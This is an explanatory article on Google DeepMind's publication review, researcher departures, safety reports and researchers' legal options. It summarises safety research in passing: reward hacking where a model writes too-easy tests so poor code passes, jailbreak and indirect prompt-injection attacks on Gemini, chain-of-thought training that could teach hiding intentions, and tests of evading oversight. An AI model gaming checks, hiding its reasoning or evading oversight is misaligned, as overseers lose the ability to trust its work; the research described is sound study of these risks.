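| Withholding a paper on flaws in OpenAI's technology | Unnamed scientists | Said that it gives the affected company time to act, then publishes |

Investing.com reported that the laboratory was "reluctant" to release papers that would help competitors or expose Gemini's weaknesses, according to the three former scientists. ITdaily made the stronger claim that researchers were not allowed to publish such papers at all. A reluctant manager may ask for another experiment or fail to reply. If an author gives up after months of this, the author could fairly call it a refusal, and the manager could fairly deny having refused.

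Managers may have stopped some of these papers in early 2024, a year before the newspaper reported it. Researchers would have had most reason to compare Gemini with GPT-4 then, since Google introduced Gemini in December 2023 and OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-4 by April 2025.

### DeepMind's reply and its critics

DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community, according to Nolan. According to Investing.com's summary, the laboratory was balancing this against strategic and competitive interests. If so, DeepMind openly accepted that competition affected what it published. It also said that it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to major conferences, ZDNet Korea reported.

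Google DeepMind still publishes many papers. Its publications page listed 269 in late 2026, described as a "selection" of recent work. This number doesn't contradict the scientists' allegations, which concerned particular subjects and results. But the insiders' claim that papers on generative AI had become practically impossible to publish looks exaggerated. *Gemini 2.5* appeared three months after the newspaper's report, and the page lists several later papers on models that generate or interpret images and video.

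DeepMind defended its handling of the paper about OpenAI's flaws by citing responsible disclosure, the practice of telling the owner of a flawed system about the problem and giving it time to fix it before publishing. It said it had released some security papers this way. Responsible disclosure is a good reason to delay a paper for a few weeks or months, but it does not address the allegation that managers held this one back because it would look hostile, since the paper would still look hostile after OpenAI had fixed the flaws. The outlets did not report whether the paper was ever published.

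Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the policy "marks the end of an era of openness and collaboration". Her company develops AI for scientific work, so it has an interest in free access to other laboratories' research. She doubted that DeepMind would now so readily release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News.

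But AlphaFold does not fit her argument well. The reported embargo covers generative AI, where Google competes with OpenAI for customers, and biologists are not in that market. The transformer fits better, because today's generative AI depends on it. A six-month embargo would only have delayed the research that followed, but a refusal to publish might have kept the idea inside Google for much longer.

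### Whether the rules drove researchers away

Some DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that they had left because of the publication rules, according to ITdaily. The summaries do not include a number. Nicholas Carlini, who left in 2025 partly over publishing, is a rare named case.

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, gave Nolan figures that appear to show a wider problem. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Worldwide, DeepMind's ratio of such hires to departures fell from about 12 to one in the second quarter of 2023 to about two to one by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline "coincided" with the tighter publication rules. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

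Zeki counted 20,900 people at ten companies using public information, so it will have missed some staff. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind hired fewer people, because younger companies were growing very fast from a small base. From 2022, research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind.

Nolan also reports a "net loss" in language models and related systems, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But these are shares of two groups of different sizes. If two people joined for each one who left, the laboratory gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so it was still adding specialists, though perhaps losing experience.

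The timing fits several explanations. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues described another frustration in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. The two halves of the laboratory had continued to work on separate continents after the merger, which complicated decisions. Fortune quoted someone who said Google usually responds to an underperforming project with a "huge reorg" and moves computing power elsewhere. Researchers who lose access to chips have a good reason to leave regardless of the publication rules.

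The departing researchers' destinations also suggest that limits on publishing were not the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all competitors that Wan and colleagues had found to be secretive about their main models. Researchers who wanted above all to publish freely would more likely have gone to a university. However, a company can hide how it builds its flagship model and still let staff publish on other subjects, so Anthropic's researchers may have more freedom than its score suggests.

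According to Nolan, DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing ground in language models. An embargo on generative AI papers could explain this pattern if it drove people out, but so could competitors' pay offers, which were highest for language-model specialists. To separate the two explanations, Zeki would need to know when the embargo began and whose papers it delayed, and then check whether those people left sooner than colleagues with similar skills. Nolan's article gives only the first and last values of the hiring ratio, so readers cannot tell whether the decline became steeper after the rules changed.

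The rules probably contributed to some departures, particularly among people who had joined DeepMind for its academic culture, but the figures don't show that they were a large part of the decline.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

In early August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president. On the same day, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer who had built much of Google's early search system with him. Two other well-known researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined them.

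The Indian Express reported that Alphabet did not explain what led to the changes or why they happened at the same time. Google's most powerful new model was late, and investors worried that the company was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. People who had worked with Hassabis had said that he often put science ahead of making money, though his allies inside Google disputed this. An unnamed source, who expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more product-oriented, said that leaders of Google's cloud-computing business welcomed him as Hassabis's successor.

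Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini's development, the Gemini app and frontier AI research, and reports directly to Pichai, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. He is therefore responsible for both the laboratory's research and the product that a critical paper might make look bad. Hassabis had been in much the same position, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen research under him since 2023, so the change may make little difference to authors.

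Kavukcuoglu has made no known public statement about when the laboratory's researchers may publish. The messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis made public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* also contain no publication rules. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work", and Hassabis that its fundamental research "continues to lead the world". That autumn, IBTimes UK, in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, and other outlets reported a Google spokesperson's statement that the company had changed the non-disparagement clause for new hires. This was the closest thing to a new rule on speech, but the clause governs criticism of the company, not the release of papers.

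## Which safety and security findings Google DeepMind publishes

On 5 March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times reported the embargo, Nicholas Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He had spent seven years at Google studying how machine-learning systems fail under attack, and his statement blamed DeepMind's leaders for making such research hard to publish. He had earlier clashed with the company's lawyers over the wording of his 2020 paper on training data.

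Carlini believed that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also believed that researchers should write papers for other scientists, without promotional "puff" or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that the leaders did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had therefore become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined Google Brain in 2018. He said he had managed to keep publishing only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

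That remark weakens DeepMind's usual defence that it still publishes hundreds of papers. If Carlini is right, some of those papers came out in spite of the review, and a less stubborn author might have given up. He could also risk being stubborn because he had been weighing a job at Anthropic, a new non-profit and an academic post. He acknowledged that few people can dictate the terms of their employment in this way. He did not say which rules he had ignored, so he may have released papers without approval or just argued with managers until they gave in.

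He gave his colleagues a longer account, with proposals for improving the process, but left the specifics out of the public version because he saw no "compelling public interest" in them. Outsiders therefore have no named paper, reviewer or delay to check. He was also joining a competitor, Anthropic, which he praised for treating safety research as something to publish. But he does not sound like he was trying to do DeepMind as much damage as possible. He admitted that Anthropic had given him some special assurances, wrote that nobody should ever trust a company completely, and exempted his DeepMind colleagues and immediate managers from his criticism.

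### Flaws in OpenAI's models

Two papers that Carlini co-wrote in his last years at Google exposed flaws in commercial language models. Both had several authors from Google DeepMind and others from universities.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models", published by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in November 2023, showed that ChatGPT could output long passages of its training data, including people's contact details. Unlike GPT-2, the subject of the 2020 paper, ChatGPT was a popular product whose training data OpenAI kept secret. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing.

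The other paper, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", came out in March 2024. It showed that a paying customer could work out a small part of the hidden internals of some commercial models. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting that part of its models, and one co-author worked at OpenAI. The paper also named Google's own PaLM 2 as vulnerable. Both companies changed their services in response.

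These papers fit DeepMind's claim that it practises responsible disclosure. They also show that managers did not always stop research that might look hostile to OpenAI, though they reportedly gave that reason for holding back another paper. But both appeared at least a year before the Financial Times described the tighter rules, and nobody has said publicly when those rules took effect. The two papers may also be among those that Carlini had to force through.

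### The safety team's papers

Carlini worked on security and privacy. A separate group, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, studies severe harms from more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual tasks. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. An outside survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists 14 safety outputs from DeepMind for that year, though the list may not be complete.

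The longest of these is "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a research plan by about 30 authors, published in April 2025. It treats AGI by 2030 as plausible. It also assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort. Progress may not be smooth over time, because AI systems might take over some of the research and speed it up. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, said that one aim was to expose the plan to criticism from inside and outside the company (Filan 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*).

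The dates suggest that the plan was approved quickly. In February, Shah (2025) wrote in *AGI Safety & Alignment @ Google DeepMind is hiring* that the team had a draft roadmap for internal use and hoped to publish one by the end of the year. The plan came out less than two months later. Albanie said he had been writing part of it in late 2024, so a six-month embargo on the finished text is unlikely.

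Google was evidently willing to publish a plan in which it says its most ambitious product could cause severe harm. But the plan concerns systems that do not exist yet, whereas "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" criticised a kind of model that Google was already using. Google also tells readers in the plan that it is preparing for the danger.

In January 2025 the team published a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program and its tests could write tests that are too easy, then write poor code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the easy tests because they led to a pass. With MONA, an overseer grades each step separately by how useful it looks for the task, so the model gains nothing from setting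 up a later cheat. Shah told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this works even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating. However, the overseer may also mark down a brilliant step that they do not understand.

### A negative result about the team's own tool

On 26 March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, reported disappointing results from one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will match a concept a person would recognise, such as "this request is harmful".

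The researchers compared the autoencoders with probes, which are much simpler. To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and fits a standard statistical formula that separates the two groups. One test measured how well each method detected harmful requests hidden in new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, confirmed to 80,000 Hours that probes succeeded about 99.9% of the time. He thought people would be more impressed by this than they should be, since nobody had yet had much chance to try to defeat the probes. The autoencoders generalised less well, and the team cut back its research on them. By December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) was describing a broader move away from trying to understand models completely.

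The result was unflattering to the team but did not threaten sales of Gemini. A reviewer strict about not helping competitors might still have objected, because researchers at Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders and the paper could save them some wasted effort. The paper came out less than a week before the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back work that might help rivals.

### Papers on Gemini's weaknesses

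Some papers report flaws in Gemini itself. "Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections", from May 2025, examines attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that Gemini will read. It reports that some defences worked against fixed attacks but failed once the attackers adapted, and that a more capable model was not necessarily safer. It also describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks better.

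In November 2025, Alex Irpan, Shah and colleagues published "Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The researchers trained models to respond the same way to a prompt with or without irrelevant additions, such as a hint about the user's opinion or jailbreak text around a harmful request. In one test, jailbreaks got harmful answers out of Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.8% of the time before the training and 2.9% afterwards. The 67.8% figure is an adverse finding about a model that Google was selling at the time.

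The team also publishes safety tests with reassuring results. "Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" (2025) tested whether current models, including Gemini, could get around human oversight or understand their own circumstances well enough to plan to do so. The researchers found that none of the models had these abilities at a worrying level.

| Paper | What it examined | Adverse finding |
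|---|---|---|
| "Scalable Extraction" (2023) | OpenAI's ChatGPT | It could reveal training data |
| "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) | Models from OpenAI and Google | Customers could recover some internals |
| MONA (January 2025) | Research experiments | Models learned to cheat; remedy offered |
| Negative results on autoencoders (March 2025) | The researchers' own tool | Worse than a simpler method |
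| "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025) | Future systems | None about a product |
| "Lessons from Defending Gemini" (May 2025) | Gemini | Hidden instructions could mislead it; partial remedy |
| "Stealth and Situational Awareness" (2025) | Current models, including Gemini | None |
| "Consistency Training" (November 2025) | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller research models | Jailbreaks often worked; remedy offered |

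Three of the eight describe a weakness in a product that Google was selling. This rules out the total ban on publishing anything unflattering about Gemini that ITdaily's summary of the Financial Times article implied, though managers may still have been reluctant to allow it.

All three also report some kind of fix. Researchers would often prefer to publish a problem together with its solution, and users are safer if they do. There is no evidence that DeepMind requires a fix before publication. If it did, the flaws that were hardest to repair would be the last to become public, and a paper could wait a long time for a fix. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, that a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage something else, and that the company can make only a few such changes at a time.

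None of the eight papers shows Gemini losing to a competitor, which is the kind of paper the Financial Times's sources said was held up. The nearest published example may be "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", which DeepMind researchers wrote with Epoch AI, a research organisation. It combines scores from many tests to put models from different developers on a single scale. Managers allowed its publication, though Shah advised against using the scale for close comparisons, such as Claude against Gemini.

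Eight well-known papers are not a random sample, and a paper that reviewers stopped would not be among them. The team's priorities also affect what research there is to publish. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they "prefer knowledge over advocacy". Their example was training a model on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), which could teach it to hide its intentions. The team studied when such training is and isn't risky, instead of building demonstrations of it going wrong. It also concentrates on future systems because it expects that much of the work on today's models won't carry over to them.

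A team with these priorities would produce few alarming papers about Gemini even without internal review. Farquhar and Shah admitted that the approach has drawbacks and had probably made them late to some useful work on present models. They thought their rivals' safety teams had a different orientation. Comparing how often each company's researchers embarrass their employer would therefore mix up what they choose to study with what they are allowed to say.

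### What team members say about approval

Shah came closest to discussing approval in his February 2025 recruitment post, less than three weeks before Carlini's statement. He wrote that DeepMind had bureaucracy and "sometimes it tries to block things for silly reasons". When something important was at stake, he wrote, the team escalated "to get the right decision instead". He said this did not happen often to any one researcher, and that it caused delays but people could work on other projects in the meantime.

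Shah was answering a general question about bureaucracy, so the things blocked may not have included papers. He was also trying to recruit people, which makes his admission more credible and his reassurance less so. Still, his account is fairly similar to Carlini's, since both described obstacles that a determined senior researcher could overcome. Shah considered them an annoyance, while Carlini found that they kept him from the work he thought most important.

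One reason for the difference may be that Shah's team had better access to DeepMind's leadership. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. Escalation would have helped Carlini less, because his complaint was about the leadership's own views on publishing.

Shah also made a rough count of papers on AGI safety, which he called a "very dumb baseline". He found that DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers in 2023 and 2024 and OpenAI produced fewer, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than DeepMind. If he is right, DeepMind's review did not keep its safety output below its competitors' in those years. Shah did not publish the list of papers he counted. He acknowledged that the count ignored the papers' quality and any work the laboratories kept private, so it cannot show whether particular kinds of result were missing.

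In the interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and released in 2026, Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself. He described Google as "paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, because it wants to be sure it can keep doing it. He took this as a reason to trust Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A company this careful about its statements is also likely to be slow to approve what its researchers write.

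He said a laboratory might reasonably withhold test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they could help someone build such a weapon. He thought companies might also reasonably withhold advances in their algorithms to keep them from spreading, though he was less sure about that. He said he wanted to keep publishing papers about the team's safety tests "where we can".

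The published record suggests that general work on safety passes review without much trouble. The interview and the two recruitment posts come from the people best placed to confirm this, but they neither do so nor explain how DeepMind approves a paper.

### When Gemini's safety reports appear

Google also publishes safety findings in the model cards it issues with its models and, for the most capable models, in separate reports under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. These documents do not depend on a researcher deciding to write a paper. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection, for instance by substantially helping someone plan a cyberattack.

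Shah wrote in the February 2025 post that because Google is not a start-up, the team had to win over many people across the company to get the framework approved, and could not rely on quick approval from Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. The first version came out shortly before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to be open about how they assess severe risks and to explain what part outsiders play in the testing.

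Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of breaking its Seoul promises. They warned that the delay set a dangerous precedent. They also complained that Google had mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them or saying whether they included the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

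Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had been through rigorous checks. It named several outside testers, including the UK institute, but said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The institute therefore could not have warned anyone about this version beforehand. Google addressed whether the tests took place, but much of the complaint was about when people could read the results.

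Google may have tested a model before release even if its report comes late. Shah told 80,000 Hours that tests for dangerous capabilities need not come before every launch. He argued that AI improves fairly steadily, so a recent result for an earlier model is good enough if the company sets its alarm level well below the point of real danger. He made an exception for tests of whether a model tends to behave badly, because small changes in training can alter that a great deal. He said that DeepMind runs many of these tests before a launch, such as whether a model will incite violence. The argument is reasonable, but the public has to trust the company until the report appears. Millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro before they could read about its risks.

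Google was more prompt with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Wiblin recalled that its frontier safety report came out at the same time as the model, and the argument shifted to the report's contents. Google has also published cards for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, but the revision date given for Argon's card does not show how soon the first version appeared after the model's release.

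### What the Gemini 3 report left out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that DeepMind had kept inconvenient details out of the Gemini 3 Pro report, and Wiblin put several of his objections to Shah. The report gave only odds ratios for persuasion, which compare two results, so readers could not tell how persuasive the model was in absolute terms. Shah replied that another team had done that work. He was confident the team was not trying to hide anything and expected it to publish a paper, probably in 2026.

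According to the report, the model solved 11 of 12 hacking challenges. It solved one by an easier route than the testers intended, but they counted it after experts judged that the model could probably have managed the harder route. DeepMind relied heavily on a second test to conclude that Gemini was below the critical level, but the report gave no numbers for it. Shah said that the test was still under development, and that if the team published details now, it would have to explain in the next report why the results were no longer comparable.

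Wiblin said a cynic would find it "awfully convenient" for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to describe. Shah answered that the report is mainly meant to record that the company has formally judged the model safe, and that outsiders who want to check the reasoning need a paper. A paper takes much longer, because a test can be reliable enough to guide a decision well before it is ready to publish.

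Mowshowitz also worried that the standard for calling a model dangerous seemed to rise each time Gemini improved. Shah said that the team had made its tests on weapons of mass destruction more rigorous between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, as it learned what to look for. He conceded that outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts.

Shah would prefer to have independent auditors examine individual test answers and how the company graded them, which he considers far more informative than a score such as 10 out of 12. Auditors could also look at weapons tests that would be dangerous to publish, if they kept the material as secure as Google does. Most readers would have to rely on the auditors' conclusions, but those would come from someone other than the developer.

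Until such audits exist, much of the detail will be in papers that few people who follow model launches see. Policy specialists told Shah they valued the model cards and safety reports for their details about testing, but when he asked about the longer paper on the same tests, most had never heard of it.

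## What researchers can do when a paper is refused

A researcher at Google DeepMind might try 1,000 jailbreak prompts on Gemini and on a competitor's model, and find that Gemini gives a harmful answer to 120 of them and the competitor's model to 40. If her managers refuse to let her publish, she can respond in several ways. Some are much riskier for her than others, and most would make only part of her evidence public.

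### Revising the paper or appealing

The researcher loses least by revising the paper. If the managers object to the comparison, she can delete the competitor's results and report only that Gemini failed 12% of the time. That is still an adverse finding, but readers would no longer learn that a safer model was available. Carlini and his co-authors got most of their evidence on training data into print by negotiating over the wording. An author can't do this if she doesn't know what the objections are, as Gebru didn't, or if the managers object to the main result.

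A researcher who appeals and wins can publish the whole paper. If she loses, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Persistence worked for Shah and Carlini, but they were senior researchers.

The people who hear an appeal may also have little interest in who is right. In a comment on Language Log's post about the parrots paper, a reader who said he had spent his career in corporate research argued that a company's management is nothing like a court system. He said a manager several levels above a dispute is responsible for the company's processes, not for establishing the facts. He was guessing about Google, but the chair of the committee that refused the chip-design rebuttal did report up to Dean, who co-wrote the paper the rebuttal criticised.

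In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company has other internal channels for concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct". These channels may not cover a disagreement over whether a paper is good enough. Paul also reports that DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May 2026 demanded an independent ethics oversight body. Their concern was military uses of their work, but such a body could also hear authors' appeals if Google created one and gave it that power.

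### Publishing without the Google names

Outside co-authors can sometimes publish a paper that Google's employees can't. Google allowed this for the parrots paper if its employees removed their names. Bender and her graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, who did not work for Google, kept theirs. Gebru could use hers because she had left Google by the time the paper appeared.

Margaret Mitchell, who worked at Google until it fired her in February 2021, became "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and gave her affiliation as "The Aether". Anyone who knew the field would have recognized her, so the name let her follow the order literally while hinting to readers that something had gone wrong. The public got the full paper, but the other three Google employees were not listed as authors and lost formal credit for their work.

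A literature survey is the easiest paper to rescue this way, because its evidence is already public. The jailbreak comparison would be harder, though an outside co-author could repeat it on the public version of Gemini. Nobody outside Google could repeat a study of Gemini's internal workings. Outside co-authors also need to be involved from the start, because an employee who sends them an unpublished draft after a refusal may be breaching her duty of confidentiality.

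### Leaving and publishing elsewhere

Researchers who resign no longer need Google's approval for new work, which is partly why Carlini left DeepMind. But they normally have to leave their code and data behind, and they are still bound by confidentiality. To publish the jailbreak comparison, a researcher who had left would have to run it again outside Google, possibly on a newer Gemini with different weaknesses.

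A researcher who leaves may also have to wait before joining a competitor. Some DeepMind contracts can keep developers from doing so for up to a year, according to a Business Insider report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. That is twice as long as the reported embargo on strategic papers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported Google's response that it uses such terms "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests, and noted that the terms are unenforceable in California. The delay could therefore affect a researcher in London but not one in California. Depending on the contract's wording, a researcher might still be free to join a university.

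A researcher who copies data to take with her, even if it is only her own results, gives the company a reason to dismiss her that has nothing to do with the paper. When Google locked Mitchell out of its network, it said that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files", Fortune reported.

### Speaking to the press

When an employee talks to reporters, the public usually learns the claim but doesn't see the data. A newspaper could report that Gemini had done worse than a competitor, but other scientists could not check the prompts or how the researcher had graded the answers. The report on the recommender-system paper was unusually strong because Reuters saw a draft and could compare it with the published text.

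Some DeepMind employees in Britain also have a non-disparagement clause in their contracts, which forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave. The Washington Post saw one contract in which the restriction had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

The clause became public in October 2026 through two resignations over Google's military work. Neither person is reported to have had a paper refused. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had been applying machine learning to electricity grids, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her last day was 20 October (Virgilio, *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*, 2026). She left because of current military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse, according to Biddle's *Google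 DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). In a BBC interview published on 21 October, she said, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life."

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified uses of AI, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. On the day of Liguori's interview, he posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

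According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Liguori also told the BBC that she did not consider talking about facts to be criticism. Whether a court would agree depends on the wording of the clause. The jailbreak comparison consists of facts, but a company lawyer could easily call its conclusion critical of Google.

After the interview, DeepMind employees in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. The Post reported on 3 November that dozens had joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji. Two current employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously. One, quoted by NDTV, said that the public "deserves to know" about AI's effects and often learns about harms only from people like them.

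Google has made two concessions. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect" from its terms for new hires. New employees still may not criticise Google while they work there. Google did not say whether it would also amend existing contracts, and there is no later report that it has.

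Employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts to give them legal certainty, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Their request is reasonable because a later executive could try to withdraw the promise, and a former employee who had relied on it might have to persuade a court to hold Google to it. If Google does not intend to use the clause against people who leave, it would lose little by deleting it.

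OpenAI had harsher terms. In a 2024 passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that banned criticism for life and forbade people to acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to the same passage, those who refused to sign could lose all the company shares they had earned. No similar penalty appears in the reports on Google's clause.

It is hard to know how many people Google's clause has silenced, because anyone who obeyed it would not have criticised the company publicly. Several employees did so when they left, including Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and published a blog post in July 2026 about its Pentagon deal. But his contract may have been different. Spider's Web points out that employees can also be wrong about a risk or unaware of the company's reasons. Google could answer a mistaken critic publicly, though,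 and it has far more of the evidence.

Deleting the clause would not let researchers publish a refused paper, because confidentiality rules would still cover the unpublished results. A former employee could say that Google had suppressed an important finding, but might not be able to say what the finding was.

### Making a legally protected disclosure

Whistleblower laws can override some of these contracts. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it tries to prevent a "protected disclosure". The law therefore creates the exception that Kirsch said his contract lacked, but doesn't affect the rest of the clause. An employee who reads only the contract may not know this. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee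 who thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, includes whistleblower rules. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. EU law would not normally help an employee in London, since Britain has left the EU. These rules differ in what they cover and whom a worker may tell.

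| | Britain | California's SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the disclosure | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and a few other wrongs | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act |
| People protected | Workers | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers and former workers who learned of the breach through their job |
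| Telling the press | Protected under strict conditions | Not covered | Usually protected only if official reports have failed or the danger is urgent |

The jailbreak comparison may fall outside all three. In Britain, the researcher would need a reasonable belief that her information was in the public interest and tended to show one of the listed wrongs. Many people would agree that it was in the public interest, but companies have no general legal duty to make a model as safe as a competitor's, so her best argument would be that the model endangered health or safety. That might work if the harmful answers were instructions for making poison, but probably not if they were insults or tips for writing spam.

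SB 53 would be even less likely to protect her. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Most successful jailbreaks pose far smaller risks. Her job might also exclude her, because a researcher who studies ordinary misuse may have no responsibility for critical safety incidents.

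In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms the models could cause. A developer can meet that requirement and still sell a model that fails three times as often as another company's. The researcher would have a stronger case if Google had hidden her results from regulators when the law required it to report them, because she would then be disclosing a breach of the law, with her measurements as evidence.

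Whistleblower laws mainly protect workers from retaliation and do not oblige an employer to publish research, so the public might still not see a refused paper. Under SB 53, a researcher could take her evidence to California's attorney general, but the attorney general's annual reports on such disclosures contain only anonymous, combined information.

A dispute at DeepMind may test how widely British whistleblowing rules apply. An engineer who handed out leaflets and emailed colleagues about Google's work for the Israeli government has brought a legal claim over the loss of his job, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. He says he was acting as a whistleblower. Google DeepMind disputes his account. The rules protect people who disclose information, so his claim may be harder to win if the leaflets mostly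 expressed opinions about work that was already public.

In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", OpenAI employees argued that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by protecting some warnings about catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. The employees also asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover "risk-related concerns". That change would do more than SB 53 to protect warnings about less extreme risks.

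## How review changes what the public learns

Researchers who resign, talk to reporters or make a legal disclosure will seldom get a full refused paper to readers. How much the public loses depends on which papers Google's reviewers stop. If they stopped papers at random, outsiders would have less to read but would be no more likely to overestimate how safe AI systems are. Selective publication does more harm, because some results are more likely to be released than others, so the published record does not reflect the research that people did.

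### Five effects

Readers never see a study that reviewers refuse to approve. They see a delayed study late, perhaps after they have bought a product or voted on a law that it concerns. When reviewers soften the wording, readers who rely on the authors' judgment come away less worried than the authors were. Researchers also never begin some studies because they expect trouble in review. Some researchers leave, and the company loses the people who would have done its next studies. The public may lose less, since people who leave can often publish elsewhere.

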